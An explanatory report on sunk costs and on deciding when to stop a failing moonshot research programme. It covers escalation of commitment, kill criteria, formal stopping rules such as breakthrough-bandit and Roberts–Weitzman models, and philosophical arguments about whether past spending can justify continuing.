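# Sunk costs and when to stop a failing moonshot research project

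## What a sunk cost is and what a decision to stop research involves

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person or organisation has spent and cannot recover. Under standard economic theory, sunk costs should not affect decisions about what to do next, but people often let them. The problem is acute for moonshots, which are costly research programmes with a low or unknown chance of success and a very large payoff if they succeed. A moonshot can run for ten years or more and cost billions of dollars before anyone knows whether it will work.

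Suppose a programme has spent $9 billion and needs $2 billion more to produce a result worth $1 billion. Stopping now would leave the funder with a loss of $9 billion, while finishing would leave it with a loss of $10 billion, because it would have paid $11 billion for something worth $1 billion. The $9 billion is spent either way, so the choice is whether to pay $2 billion more for something worth $1 billion. The answer would be the same if the programme had already spent $9 million or $90 billion.

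If the finished result would be worth $3 billion, the funder should finish the project, because finishing loses $8 billion overall and stopping loses $9 billion. Nobody who knew these figures at the start would have begun the project.

| | Result worth $1 billion | Result worth $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | −9 | −9 |
| Finish | −9 − 2 + 1 = −10 | −9 − 2 + 3 = −8 |
| Better choice | Stop | Finish |

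### Costs that still count

Stopping a real project usually costs money, which the example leaves out. In *Knee deep in the big muddy*, a lecture on failing projects, Drummond (2015) lists penalty charges to contractors, redundancy payments, lease obligations and the expense of ripping out half-finished works. When the consultancy Accenture decided to leave a project to build electronic patient records for Britain's National Health Service (NHS), it faced possible penalties of about £1 billion, later reduced to about £650 million. These closing costs are not sunk, because an organisation can still avoid or postpone them by continuing.

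Salvage value is the value of what the owner can still use or sell after stopping a project, such as patents, staff, data or equipment. It counts in favour of stopping only if finishing the project would use it up or keep it from being used elsewhere. Measurements that the owner keeps either way do not affect the decision, just as the $9 billion did not.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same money, people and equipment. It can justify stopping even a programme that is going well. *If at first you don't succeed, then what?* (Drummond, 2009) describes how Tullow Oil wrote off millions of pounds of investment in the North Sea and elsewhere to pursue better prospects in Africa. Some of the new African wells later proved dry, so the alternative needs as sceptical an estimate as the programme it would replace.

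All of this fits in one line. Let V be the value of the finished result, C the remaining cost, S the salvage value, K the closing cost and A the net gain from the best other use of the resources. Finishing is better than stopping when

V − C > S − K + A

Past spending does not appear in the formula. Closing costs can reverse the first answer above. With V at $1 billion and C at $2 billion, finishing loses a further $1 billion, but the funder should still finish if cancellation would cost $1.5 billion. Opportunity cost can reverse the second answer. With V at $3 billion and C at $2 billion, finishing gains $1 billion, but the funder should stop if it could gain $1.5 billion by putting the same $2 billion elsewhere and cannot afford both. The formula treats the choice as final, so it leaves out option value, the worth of being able to decide later with better information.

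### The sunk-cost effect and escalation of commitment

The sunk-cost effect makes people more willing to continue something the more they have already spent on it. Drummond's 2009 lecture describes an experiment that isolates the effect. People imagine having two identical frozen meals, both at their eat-by date, one bought for £8.99 and the other for £4.99, and they can eat only one. Some choose the more expensive meal because throwing it away seems more wasteful. This preference is a bias because the meals have the same future value and differ only in the price already paid.

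Escalation of commitment means putting more resources, for any reason, into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, define it more narrowly, as continuing when objective evidence indicates that doing so is unwise, which makes escalation a mistake by definition. The wider meaning suits research better, since the people involved usually disagree about whether continuing is unwise. Kelly and Milkman treat sunk costs as only one influence on escalation. Others are the wish to justify an earlier choice, selective attention to good news, reluctance to accept a certain loss, fear of looking inconsistent, and the desire to finish a project that seems nearly complete.

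Escalation can also have rational causes, such as the high cost of closing a project. A manager whose job depends on the project may be right to prolong it for personal reasons while the employer loses money. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) presents a model in which managers recommit resources to a project and escalation occurs without any decision error.

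As spending on a programme goes up, the remaining bill normally goes down, so managers have better reason to continue a nearly finished programme than a new one. Suppose a programme costs $11 billion in total and its result is worth $3 billion. It isn't worth starting, but once $9 billion has been spent, it is worth finishing for the remaining $2 billion. An outsider who sees managers continue cannot tell from that alone whether they are doing so because of the $9 billion already spent or because only $2 billion remains to be paid.

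### Why moonshots are hard to judge

For a moonshot, V is the chance of success multiplied by the payoff. Suppose success would be worth $30 billion and finishing still costs $2 billion, with nothing to salvage and no closing costs. At a one-in-ten chance, V is $3 billion and the programme should continue, but at one in twenty, V is $1.5 billion and it should stop. The break-even chance is one in fifteen, and it is doubtful that anyone can reliably tell whether the odds of doing something for the first time are above or below that.

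Years of failure do not help much in deciding whether to stop a project, because a sound one would have them too. Clinical reports in 1992 and 1993 showed that the hormone GLP-1, now the basis of a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, worked in diabetic patients. But its half-life in the blood was only one to two minutes, so patients needed an infusion, according to *The discovery and development of GLP-1 based drugs*. Drugs that imitate it then caused so much nausea in early trials that the work nearly ended, according to *For Weight Loss*, a review of the field. Regulators approved the first such drug in April 2005. The London Stock Exchange's TAURUS project, a computer system for settling share trades, also ran late, and its team also believed, wrongly, that it needed only more time and a bit more money. Three years into construction, the Exchange's chief executive brought in outside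 consultants, who found that nobody had yet designed the operating system.

A moonshot may also earn nothing until it is finished, so its owner can't take falling sales as a warning, as the owner of an ordinary product can. Progress reports are a poor substitute. Drummond points out that a project can be 90% complete and still be in doubt if the hardest part comes last, as it may when that part needs new technology.

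The third difficulty is the lack of comparable projects. A drug company can start from a known failure rate and adjust it. According to Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008), 80% to 90% of the candidates that enter clinical trials at large firms never reach the market. The funder of a first-of-its-kind machine has no such figure and must rely on estimates from the people who want to build it. Novelty may also add to the reluctance to stop. Schmidt and Calantone's *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* hypothesizes that managers resist ending highly innovative projects more than routine ones, perhaps because innovative projects excite them.

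### Three ways a target can fail

A programme's target is the result its founders said it was meant to achieve when they obtained the money. The programme may fail because the target is physically or technically impossible, because it is possible but too expensive, or because it is no longer wanted, even if it is possible and affordable.

The clearest reason to stop a research project is that its goal is impossible, since more money would not help, but impossibility is hard to establish. The short life of GLP-1 in the blood blocked only one route to a practical drug, though it might have seemed to rule out all of them. Researchers then found a similar molecule, with a half-life of two to four hours, in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard.

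A target that is too expensive may become affordable if costs fall, so one option is to pause the project and keep the data and key staff instead of closing everything. If demand has disappeared, technical progress doesn't justify continuing. Long programmes run this risk because needs change while they are under way. In 2009 Drummond noted that the military equipment then in use had been specified for the Cold War and Northern Ireland, and that the NHS patient record system might be largely redundant on arrival because hospital trusts were building their own. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew as intended but never had an economic case.

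Good laboratory results therefore do not protect a project from being stopped. *Commercializing Successful Biomedical Technologies*, a guide to developing drugs and devices, lists reasons companies end projects with sound data, including competition, patent problems, shortage of money, and a change of strategy after a merger. Some of these reasons reflect on the worth of the target, but a change of strategy after a merger may reflect only who is now in charge.

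### Stopping too late and stopping too early

An organisation stops too late when it keeps paying after the remaining cost exceeds the return it can reasonably expect. It stops too early when it gives up a programme that was worth continuing on the evidence it had or could have obtained cheaply. A bad outcome does not by itself show that the organisation made either error, because a funder can be right to back a project with a one-in-ten chance of success even if it then fails.

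The drug company Eli Lilly made both errors with two molecules that Harvard Business Review calls X32 and 4AB. Lilly began work on X32, a candidate for treating psychosis, in 2001. Three years later, brain scans showed that little of it reached the central nervous system. The team argued that minute amounts would be enough and kept going. In 2006 managers handed the drug to Chorus, a small separate unit whose staff had no stake in any product. Within seven months, Chorus showed that X32 had no therapeutic benefit. Lilly had dropped 4AB, a candidate for neurological disorders, before testing it in patients, because similar molecules had affected vision. Chorus ran several small trials, found no visual problems and signs of a benefit, and Lilly resumed development. Those results were provisional, because 4AB was still in mid-stage trials in 2008. In both cases, Lilly had made its original decision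 without a cheap experiment that would have given it more information.

Kumar and Operti (2023), in *Missed chances and unfulfilled hopes*, call the two mistakes commission errors and omission errors. Nokia made a commission error when it stayed with its Symbian operating system although rival systems were better. Motorola made an omission error when it developed a phone camera before its competitors but did not see its value, so the lead engineers took the project elsewhere. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Earlier studies they review found that centralised decision-making leads firms to reject more good ideas, while distributed decision-making leads them to accept more bad ones.

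Chesbrough, who studies how companies handle early-stage technology, observes that most have policies to limit false positives (projects that look better than they are), but few do anything about false negatives (projects that look worse than they are). One reason is that stopping a project too early leaves little evidence of the mistake. A programme that runs too long produces overruns, audits and sometimes a half-built structure, but nobody learns what a programme stopped too soon would have found.

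An oil well in Libya shows how stopping a project can completely hide what it would have found. The entrepreneur Bunker Hunt applied for a drilling licence in 1953 and found nothing for years. In 1961 his partner BP drilled three wells on his concession, judged them dry and told the rig superintendent to come home. The superintendent drilled ten more feet in the third hole for luck before withdrawing the bit, and struck one of the world's largest oil fields. Drummond considers the order to stop technically correct, since each dry well lowers the odds of finding oil. If the superintendent had obeyed at once, the record would have shown three dry holes and a sensible withdrawal. She adds that if those ten feet had been dry too, he might have been tempted to try another ten.

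Most known cases of stopping a project too early are ones where somebody else revived the project. Xerox, for example, abandoned projects that later drove the success of the technology companies Documentum and 3Com. Such cases show that the error happens but are little help in estimating how often, because abandoned projects that would have failed anyway attract no attention, and neither do good ones that nobody revived.

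### Retargeting, kill criteria and champions

Retargeting means replacing the original target with an easier or different one while the programme continues. It can be a sound decision. When tests showed that Denver airport's automated baggage system did not work, the authorities settled for a semi-automated one because they needed to open the airport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* counts redirection, along with abandonment, as a form of de-escalation. But a new target can also hide the failure of the old one, so it should be judged like any other proposal, by whether it is worth its own remaining cost.

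A kill criterion is a measurable condition, with a date, that an organisation sets in advance for stopping a project. In a laboratory study, *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, people who had received ambiguous early results put in more money once the results turned bad, but having a standard to judge by weakened this tendency. A kill criterion should concern results, because a rule to stop at a spending limit brings sunk cost back into the decision. Drummond cites experiments in which people cut investment as a budget ran out, even though an exhausted budget is not evidence of whether a project is worth completing.

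A champion is the leader who started a project or has publicly staked a reputation on it. Harvard Business Review describes a chemicals company whose management introduced staged decisions and rigorous reviews. The failure rate did not improve, because skilful champions always found the numbers to get their projects through. But champions' conviction also keeps good projects going through bad years. Lotte Knudsen, who by 1995 led the Novo Nordisk group trying to turn GLP-1 into a medicine, correctly believed from the outset that it would treat obesity as well as diabetes.

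## Rules for deciding when to stop

The formula in the previous section compares finishing a project with abandoning it for good. Research managers can usually also pay for another year, look at the results and decide again. For this they need a stopping rule, which is a way to decide from current knowledge whether to continue or stop. Economists have derived such rules for projects that show no visible progress until a sudden success, and for projects in which each stage of work changes the finished result's estimated value.

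### Waiting for a breakthrough

Suppose that nobody knows whether a target is reachable and that the only way to find out is to keep trying. Four quantities describe the programme:

- p is the probability that the target is reachable, and p0 is that probability at the start.
- λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which success arrives if the target is reachable. At λ = 0.1, a reachable target takes ten years on average.
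- V is what success would be worth once it happened. (In the previous section, V also included the chance of success.)
- c is the cost of a year's work.

If the target is reachable, the probability of working for t years without success is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If it is unreachable, the probability is 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the target is reachable after t years without success:

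p(t) = p0 e^(−λt) / [p0 e^(−λt) + (1 − p0)]

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning p divided by 1 − p:

p(t) / (1 − p(t)) = [p0 / (1 − p0)] · e^(−λt)

At λ = 0.1, the odds that the target is reachable fall by about 9.5% with each year without success. If the probability starts at p0 = 0.3, it falls to 0.28 after one year, 0.26 after two and 0.21 after five. The decline is slow because even a reachable target would usually take longer than a year.

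To find the point at which to stop, consider a short further period of dt years. The work costs c·dt. It succeeds with probability pλ·dt, so its expected gain is pλV·dt. The gain exceeds the cost only while p is above the threshold

p* = c / (λV)

To decide whether to continue, a team only needs to consider whether the next short step is worth its cost. Success ends the project, and any other result lowers p, the estimated probability that the project can succeed, so if the next step isn't worth its cost, no later step will be.

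The stopping time T is the moment when p(t) reaches p*. Putting p* into the odds formula gives

[p0 / (1 − p0)] · e^(−λT) = p* / (1 − p*)

and solving for T gives

T = (1/λ) ln[(p0 / (1 − p0)) · ((1 − p*) / p*)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If p0 is already below p*, the programme should not start.

For a programme with p0 = 0.3, λ = 0.1, V = $50 billion and c = $1 billion, the threshold p* is 1/(0.1 × 50), or 0.2. The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and (1 − p*)/p* is 4. Their product is 1.71, which has a natural logarithm of 0.54. Dividing this by λ gives a T of about 5.4 years.

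By then the programme has spent $5.4 billion. As in the earlier formula, the calculation does not include that sum, and those years affect the result only through the evidence they produced.

Stopping on the right date still means giving up some good projects. Of 1,000 programmes like this one, 300 have reachable targets, and about 125 succeed before the date. The other 875 stop, and 175 of them, or one in five, would have succeeded eventually. Stopping on that date means losing more than half of the reachable targets, but the average programme still makes about $1.2 billion before discounting for time.

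The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Threshold p* | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | After 5.4 years |
| V doubled to $100 billion | 0.1 | After 13.5 years |
| p0 raised to 0.5 | 0.2 | After 13.9 years |
| λ doubled to 0.2 | 0.1 | After 6.7 years |
| λ halved to 0.05 | 0.4 | Never start |
| c doubled to $2 billion | 0.4 | Never start |

An inflated V can justify almost any delay in stopping. Raising V to $500 billion moves the stopping date to about 30 years. V is the easiest figure for a champion to exaggerate, because nobody can check it until the programme succeeds. Suppose success is worth $50 billion, but the funder believes it is worth $100 billion and pays for 13.5 years. The expected gain of $1.2 billion then becomes an expected loss of about $0.6 billion.

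The formulas also assume that the team learns at once whether its work has succeeded. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) studies a funding agency whose experiments produce results only after a delay. The paper cites a median of 7.3 years between a new drug's first human trial and its approval. The agency's threshold rises to p*·e^(rD), where D is the delay in years and r is the yearly discount rate, because the agency pays now for a prize it receives later. In the worked example, with a 5% discount rate, a delay of 7.3 years raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.29. A delay of ten years raises it to 0.33, so the programme should never start.

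When results are delayed, there is also no single stopping date. While early experiments are still running, one of them may already have succeeded, which would make new experiments a waste. Klein and colleagues find that the agency does best by alternating between falling and rising investment. It may therefore be sensible for the agency to cut funding while it waits for results, then raise it if they are negative.

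### Why it can be rational to continue at an expected loss

In the breakthrough model, a team in its fifth year is no closer to success than it was in its first. Most large programmes, however, produce interim results, such as prototypes or cost estimates, that change the forecast of what the finished result will be worth. This creates option value, because a funder can stop after bad news instead of paying for the whole programme to find out whether it is any good.

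Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981), in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, explain this with a two-stage project. Suppose the first stage costs $1 billion, the second costs $3 billion, and the expected benefit of finishing is $3 billion. A funder who had to commit to both stages would expect to lose $1 billion and should refuse. But suppose the first stage will show whether the expected benefit is $7 billion or minus $1 billion, with equal chances. If it is $7 billion, the funder pays for the second stage and gains $4 billion, and if it is minus $1 billion, the funder stops. The funder can then expect to gain $1 billion overall, which is half of $4 billion minus the $1 billion cost of the first stage.

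Half of such projects end after the first stage, having spent $1 billion and produced nothing. Weitzman and his coauthors say that money was not wasted, because the possibility of stopping early was the reason to begin.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, extend the idea to a project with a great many small stages. Let C be the expected cost of finishing from the present point, μ (mu) the expected benefit of the finished project before subtracting C, and σ (sigma) the standard deviation of that benefit, a measure of how uncertain it is. The funder should continue if and only if

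C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

Y is a random quantity, normally distributed (on a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average value of Y when Y is at least μ.

The rule assumes that the funder pays as the work proceeds, receives the benefit only if every stage is complete, and can stop at any time at no cost. It also assumes that the possible benefits follow a normal distribution throughout. Its most important assumption is that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, so that when half the cost remains, half the uncertainty remains.

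The derivation splits the value of the project into two parts:

value = (μ − C) + O

The first part is what a funder who had to finish would expect to gain or lose. O is the option value. To find it, Roberts and Weitzman require the project's value today to equal its average value after the next small stage, minus the cost of that stage. At the stopping point the value must be zero, and it must approach zero smoothly. These conditions give

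O = [P(Y ≥ μ) / P(Y ≥ m)] · (E[Y | Y ≥ μ] − μ)

where P means probability and m is the lowest acceptable μ. At the stopping point μ equals m, so the fraction is 1 and the value of the project becomes

m − C + E[Y | Y ≥ m] − m = E[Y | Y ≥ m] − C

This is zero when C = E[Y | Y ≥ m], which is the rule. There is little intuition for it beyond the algebra, and Weitzman and colleagues say that the formula has no simple explanation.

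With C at $4 billion, the rule gives these cutoffs, in billions of dollars:

| σ | Lowest acceptable μ | Expected result at that μ if the funder had to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −2.8 |
| 5 | About 0 | −4 |
| 8 | −4.1 | −8.1 |

With no uncertainty, the funder should continue only if the benefit covers the remaining cost. As σ rises, the funder can accept a worse forecast, because it can finish the project if the news is good and stop if it is bad. For example, if σ = 4 and μ = 3, a funder who had to finish would expect to lose $1 billion. The right to stop is worth about $1.4 billion, so continuing is worth about $0.4 billion.

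A negative μ can be acceptable once σ exceeds about 1.25 times C. A negative benefit means the finished technology would be worse than what people already use. The funder would never complete such a project, but it may pay for a few more stages to see whether the forecast improves.

The forecast for such a project has to improve for the funder to continue. With σ = 8 and C = 4, a forecast of −3 is good enough. When half the cost remains, σ is 4 and C is 2, and the lowest acceptable forecast has risen to −2.1. If the forecast is still −3, the funder should have stopped by then.

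σ should include only uncertainty that the work itself can remove. If a programme's worth depends mainly on what customers will want in twenty years, and no experiment can settle that, this uncertainty adds nothing to option value.

Roberts and Weitzman assume that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to cost, as a compromise between one economist who thought it fell faster and another who thought it often fell more slowly. When early work removes much of the doubt for little money, as wind-tunnel tests on small models do for a new aircraft, the funder should be lenient at the beginning and stricter later. If the uncertainty lasts until near the end, as in Drummond's projects whose hardest part comes last, the funder should be strict early on and demand a benefit close to the full remaining cost. Where managers can choose the order of the work, they should begin with the stages that give the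 most information per dollar.

The rule also assumes that a small amount of work changes the forecast only a little, so it doesn't account for sudden breakthroughs. It therefore suits developing a new aircraft better than searching for a molecule that either works or doesn't.

Weitzman and colleagues applied the rule to whether the US government should subsidise the development of liquid fuel from coal. Using data from 1980, they assumed that a $10 billion subsidy would lead after ten years to an industry producing a million barrels a day. They also assumed that the programme would reduce the standard deviation of the fuel's cost by $10 a barrel. On those figures, the government should continue as long as it expected coal fuel to cost no more than $11 a barrel above imported oil. At that limit, the industry's expected benefit is roughly minus $43 billion.

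That cutoff depends on how much people would learn from the programme. If the reduction in the standard deviation is $5 a barrel instead of $10, the cutoff falls from $11 to about $2.50 under the same formula. Existing estimates of the fuel's cost ran from $24 to $80 a barrel, so there was plenty to learn, but nobody could measure in advance how much of it they would learn by spending $10 billion.

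### When new projects keep arriving

Both rules take the cost of continuing as given, but much of that cost is opportunity cost for a research group with other ideas to pursue. *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One* (McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2018) examines how long a firm should work on an uncertain project if its only alternative is to search for another.

According to *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, the researchers' own summary in INSEAD Knowledge, the best time to stop a project hardly changes with its chance of success, as long as that chance is below about 50%. A firm can estimate the best stopping time fairly accurately from how quickly it finds new projects and how quickly its successful projects usually succeed.

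A simplified version shows why. Suppose a team takes s years on average to find a project, works on it until it succeeds or T years have passed, and then searches again. All projects have the same p, λ and V, and a year of searching costs the same as a year of work. The number of successes per year is

p(1 − e^(−λT)) / [s + (1 − p)T + p(1 − e^(−λT))/λ]

The top line is the chance that a project succeeds within T years, and the bottom line is the average time that each project takes, including the search. The T that makes this as large as possible satisfies

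e^(λT) = 1 + λT + λs/(1 − p)

With λ = 0.1 and a two-year search, the team should stop after 5.9 years if p is 0.05, 6.7 years if it is 0.3, and 7.8 years if it is 0.5. In the breakthrough model, raising p0 from 0.3 to 0.5 moved the stopping date from 5.4 years to 13.9. The date changes less here because a low p makes both the present project and its replacement less attractive. V doesn't affect the date for the same reason, although a project's champion could still gain time by persuading managers that it is worth far more than the rest.

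The speed of the search for a new project matters more. If the search takes six months instead of two years, the stopping time at p = 0.3 falls from 6.7 years to 3.6. This is much more useful to a drug company with a steady supply of candidates than to a national laboratory built around one machine, which has nothing comparable to move on to.

### Why outside funders may stop too early

So far, the person deciding whether to stop has also controlled the money. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005) models an entrepreneur who runs a project with investors' funds. In the model, funding ends earlier than it should, even though nobody makes an error of reasoning.

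The entrepreneur can divert investors' money to her own purposes, so they must promise her enough of the eventual prize to make honest work the better choice. As the project's prospects fade, a given share is worth less to her, and Bergemann and Hege find that the necessary reward therefore rises. That leaves less for the investors, who withdraw while the project as a whole is still worth continuing.

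The worked example shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose the entrepreneur would gain ten cents from every dollar she diverted. If we consider only the next short period, she will work honestly if her reward for success, w, satisfies pλw ≥ 0.1c. The investors keep V − w and also pay c, so they break even only if pλV is at least 1.1c. This raises their threshold from 0.2 to 0.22, so they stop after about 4.2 years instead of 5.4.

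In the model, funding stops too early whether or not investors can see how the entrepreneur uses the money. Close observation may even leave both sides worse off. Investors who cannot observe her are in effect committed to a fixed end date. Observation removes that commitment, and investors eventually release money more slowly.

The result applies to outside funders who fear that their money will be misused. It gives no reason to expect early stopping inside a large company or a government, where the project's champion may control the budget and have a strong incentive to prolong the work.

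### Slowing down instead of stopping

In the models above, a project has a single approach that either works or doesn't. Many research programmes can choose among several approaches, as the GLP-1 researchers could. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) shows that having this choice can reverse the models' conclusion.

In their model, at most one approach out of a very large number will work, and possibly none will. Each is equally likely to be the right one, but some cost far more to test, so the researcher begins with the cheapest. Each failure makes the researcher more pessimistic about the target but more optimistic about the next experiment. For example, if there are ten approaches and a 50% chance that one of them works, each has a 5% chance. If the first five fail, the chance that any approach works falls to one in three, but the chance for each of the remaining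 five rises to 6.7%.

Benkert and Letina prove that a search worth starting should never stop before it succeeds. Suppose the researcher planned a last round, testing every approach worth its cost, down to one that only just broke even. If they all failed, each untested approach would become more likely to work, so those costing slightly more would now be worth testing, and stopping would be a mistake. Since there may be nothing to find, the search may go on forever.

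Yearly spending falls over time. The remaining approaches become more and more expensive, so the researcher tests fewer each year, and the effort shrinks towards zero. Hu and Zou (2025), in *Efficient Resource Allocation in Discrete-time Breakthrough Bandit Models*, reach a similar result for a single approach when extra work in the same year brings diminishing returns. The team gradually reduces the time it spends but never stops completely.

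Benkert and Letina use their result to challenge a proposal by McCardle and colleagues, who observed that searches often last longer than seems best and suggested setting an "alarm clock" to end them. An outsider who sees only a run of failures may think a search has gone on too long when the researchers have good reason to continue. Benkert and Letina urge such outsiders to be cautious, and suggest tracking how the intensity of a search changes as well as whether it continues.

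This argument is a poor defence of a programme that still spends $1 billion a year after a decade of failure, because spending in the model dwindles over time. It also holds only if staying open has no fixed cost. A laboratory with a large building and permanent staff has to pay a minimum amount every year, and the gain from further tests would eventually shrink below that amount. The laboratory would then have to move to a much smaller base or close. The argument is strongest for a small team with many untested ideas.

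### Which inputs an organisation can estimate

An organisation usually knows its current yearly cost, c, but the remaining cost, C, is harder to estimate. The Roberts–Weitzman rule needs an estimate of C that is as likely to be too high as too low. If a company's earlier projects cost 50% more than forecast on average, it should add 50% to the next forecast instead of waiting for the overrun to appear.

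An organisation that has finished many similar projects can estimate the success rate λ from its records. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018), for example, uses past proposals for internet standards to estimate how fast teams learn whether an idea is publishable. For the first machine of its kind, λ is largely a guess. Years without success make it likely that λ is lower than the team first thought. This is a further reason to stop, which the simple formula leaves out.

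For most moonshots, p0 and V are guesses too, and so is the amount of uncertainty the next stage of work will remove. These inputs affect the stopping date most, so a calculated date such as 5.4 years looks far more precise than it is.

One safeguard is to write down the inputs and the stopping date before work begins. Alphabet's moonshot laboratory, X, tries to do something similar with kill criteria. With the original estimates on record, a champion who later wants more time has to explain, for example, why V has doubled.

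A funder can also use the formula to work out how much success would have to be worth to justify another year. In the worked example, p has fallen to about 0.14 after ten years without success. An eleventh year is worth its $1 billion cost only if success is worth at least c/(λp), or about $73 billion. A funder that doesn't know what success is worth may still be able to tell whether $73 billion is plausible.

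## Whether past spending can ever be a good reason to continue

None of the stopping rules above has a term for money already spent. They follow the standard view in economics and decision theory that only future consequences should affect a choice. Several philosophers and economists reject that view or think people apply it too widely.

### What the standard view allows

Arkes and Blumer's 1985 paper on the psychology of sunk cost quotes an executive who wanted the nuclear industry to start building plants before its opponents noticed. Once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground, the executive said, nobody in their right mind would stop the work. Arkes and Blumer reply that this reasoning is irrational, however compelling it seems. A partly built plant might be worth finishing because the remaining cost is smaller, but not because of what has already been spent on it.

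In *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (2020), the philosopher Ryan Doody says that a person "honours" sunk costs if she continues but would have stopped had she not spent the money and had everything else been the same. Someone who uses a $100 opera ticket, but would never pay $1,000 at the door, is not honouring a sunk cost. Everything else would not have been the same without the ticket, because it made going cheaper. A research funder can apply the test by imagining that it received the half-finished work as a gift, with the same prospects and remaining costs. If it would abandon the gift but continues the programme it paid for, it is honouring sunk costs.

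Under the standard view, the past can still matter, but only through its effect on the future or as evidence about it. Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* gives an example of each. Someone considering a lower-paid job should remember her mortgage, because she will still have to make the payments. Someone starting a diet should remember how earlier diets went, because they help to predict how this one will go.

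Some arguments for counting past spending change a term in the earlier formula, V − C > S − K + A, so they fit the standard view. An argument against that view has to add a term for the past.

### Past spending as evidence

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that it is often rational to take sunk costs into account, because past spending carries information, people care about their reputations, and money and time are limited.

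In Baliga and Ely's theory in *Mnemonomics*, people forget some of their reasons for starting a project, and the amount they spent is a clue to those reasons. Suppose a new research director takes over a programme whose first stage cost $4 billion, and the original forecasts are missing. If her predecessors were sensible, they expected the finished result to be worth at least $4 billion more than the cost of the later stages. She could infer much less from a first stage that cost $400 million.

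High early spending can also be a reason to stop, since it may mean that the later stages will be expensive too. When Baliga and Ely had people play a simple version of their model, high sunk costs made participants less willing to finish a project, but more willing once the researchers limited what they could remember.

This argument also applies to organisations, which lose knowledge when staff leave. It can justify more spending, but only if the predecessors judged well and nothing has since contradicted them. A director who still has the original forecasts should read those instead. When past years are evidence about whether a target is reachable, as in the breakthrough model, each year without success counts in favour of stopping.

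### Past spending as a limit on what is left

Spending also reduces the money and time available for anything else. Suppose a company began with $11 billion and has spent $9 billion on a programme that needs $2 billion more to produce a result worth $3 billion. A rival idea would cost $5 billion and be worth $9 billion. If the company still had $5 billion, it should switch, because it would gain $4 billion instead of $1 billion. But it has only $2 billion left, so it cannot afford the rival idea and should finish the programme.

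Here the $9 billion changes the right decision because it lowers A, the gain available elsewhere, so the argument fits the standard view. The argument is strong for a small firm that cannot raise more money and for a scientist near retirement who has no time to master another field. It is weaker for a government or a large company, which can usually find $5 billion for an idea worth $9 billion.

### Reputation and trust

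A funder known for abandoning projects may find that suppliers want payment in advance and that specialists prefer to work elsewhere. These losses are in the future, so they belong with the closing costs, K. In a comment on *Sunk Costs* (2004), a blog post by the philosopher Brian Weatherson, the economist John Quiggin observed that costs of this kind look sunk but are an investment in reputation.

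Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, tested whether people trust those who persist. They ran three preregistered experiments, recruiting 3,888 American adults and analysing the answers of 2,620 after excluding those who failed comprehension checks.

In the first experiment, 429 people read about a chief executive whose company had completed 90% of a product's development when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive paid to finish the inferior product, and others read that the executive stopped development to limit the company's losses. Readers gave the executive who continued higher scores for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The difference in perceived ability was smaller and not statistically significant. Readers also thought the executive who continued was funnier, so a generally good impression may explain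 part of the result.

The second experiment measured trust with money. Each of 602 observers received a small bonus and could send any part of it to a person who had supposedly faced the same choice as the executive. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the recipient could return a share. Observers sent an average of 60% of their money to people who had continued and 47% to people who had stopped, a difference that Dorison and colleagues report as 29%. The recipients were fictitious and the researchers assigned their choices at random, so the choice must have caused the difference.

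In the third experiment, 1,589 other participants made the choice themselves and then decided how much money to return to an observer. Those who continued returned 35% of the money, and those who stopped returned 31%. This is only a correlation, so continuing did not necessarily make anyone more trustworthy. People who stay committed to a project may also tend to honor a stranger's trust. Participants were no more likely to continue when they knew the observer would see their choice. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may already have absorbed how others would judge them.

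In related experiments from a dissertation by Umphres (2020), observers rated people who continued after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. Observers apparently value loyalty to an earlier decision rather than a willingness to spend.

The sums in these experiments were small and the participants met only once, so the size of the effect in a boardroom is unknown. The results are also hard to apply to organisations, because the executive in the story gains the trust while the company pays for the inferior product. The experiments therefore help explain why leaders persist, but they justify persistence only if the organisation itself gains more than it loses by continuing. In this report's first example, where finishing loses a further $1 billion, the gain to the funder's own reputation would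 have to be worth more than $1 billion.

An organisation may also be able to protect its reputation without continuing to fund a failing project. Dorison and colleagues expected persistence to signal integrity because it makes a leader's actions consistent with earlier ones. A leader who announces a kill criterion and then stops when the project meets it is also consistent. The experiments did not test this, but the researchers recommend that organisations let leaders earn trust by weighing costs and benefits at key decisions.

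A reputation for never giving up has risks. Weatherson compares it to throwing away the steering wheel in a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly does this may force the other to swerve, but can no longer turn if circumstances change. Similarly, a laboratory known for never quitting might discourage competitors, but it would be stuck with its project if its own results were poor.

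### Binding oneself against temptation

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), argued that people can put their tendency to honour sunk costs to good use. The Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of someone who thinks on Friday that she ought to go to a concert on Saturday, but doubts that she will. Buying the ticket in advance makes her more likely to go, and she can show it to a friend as evidence that she means to be there.

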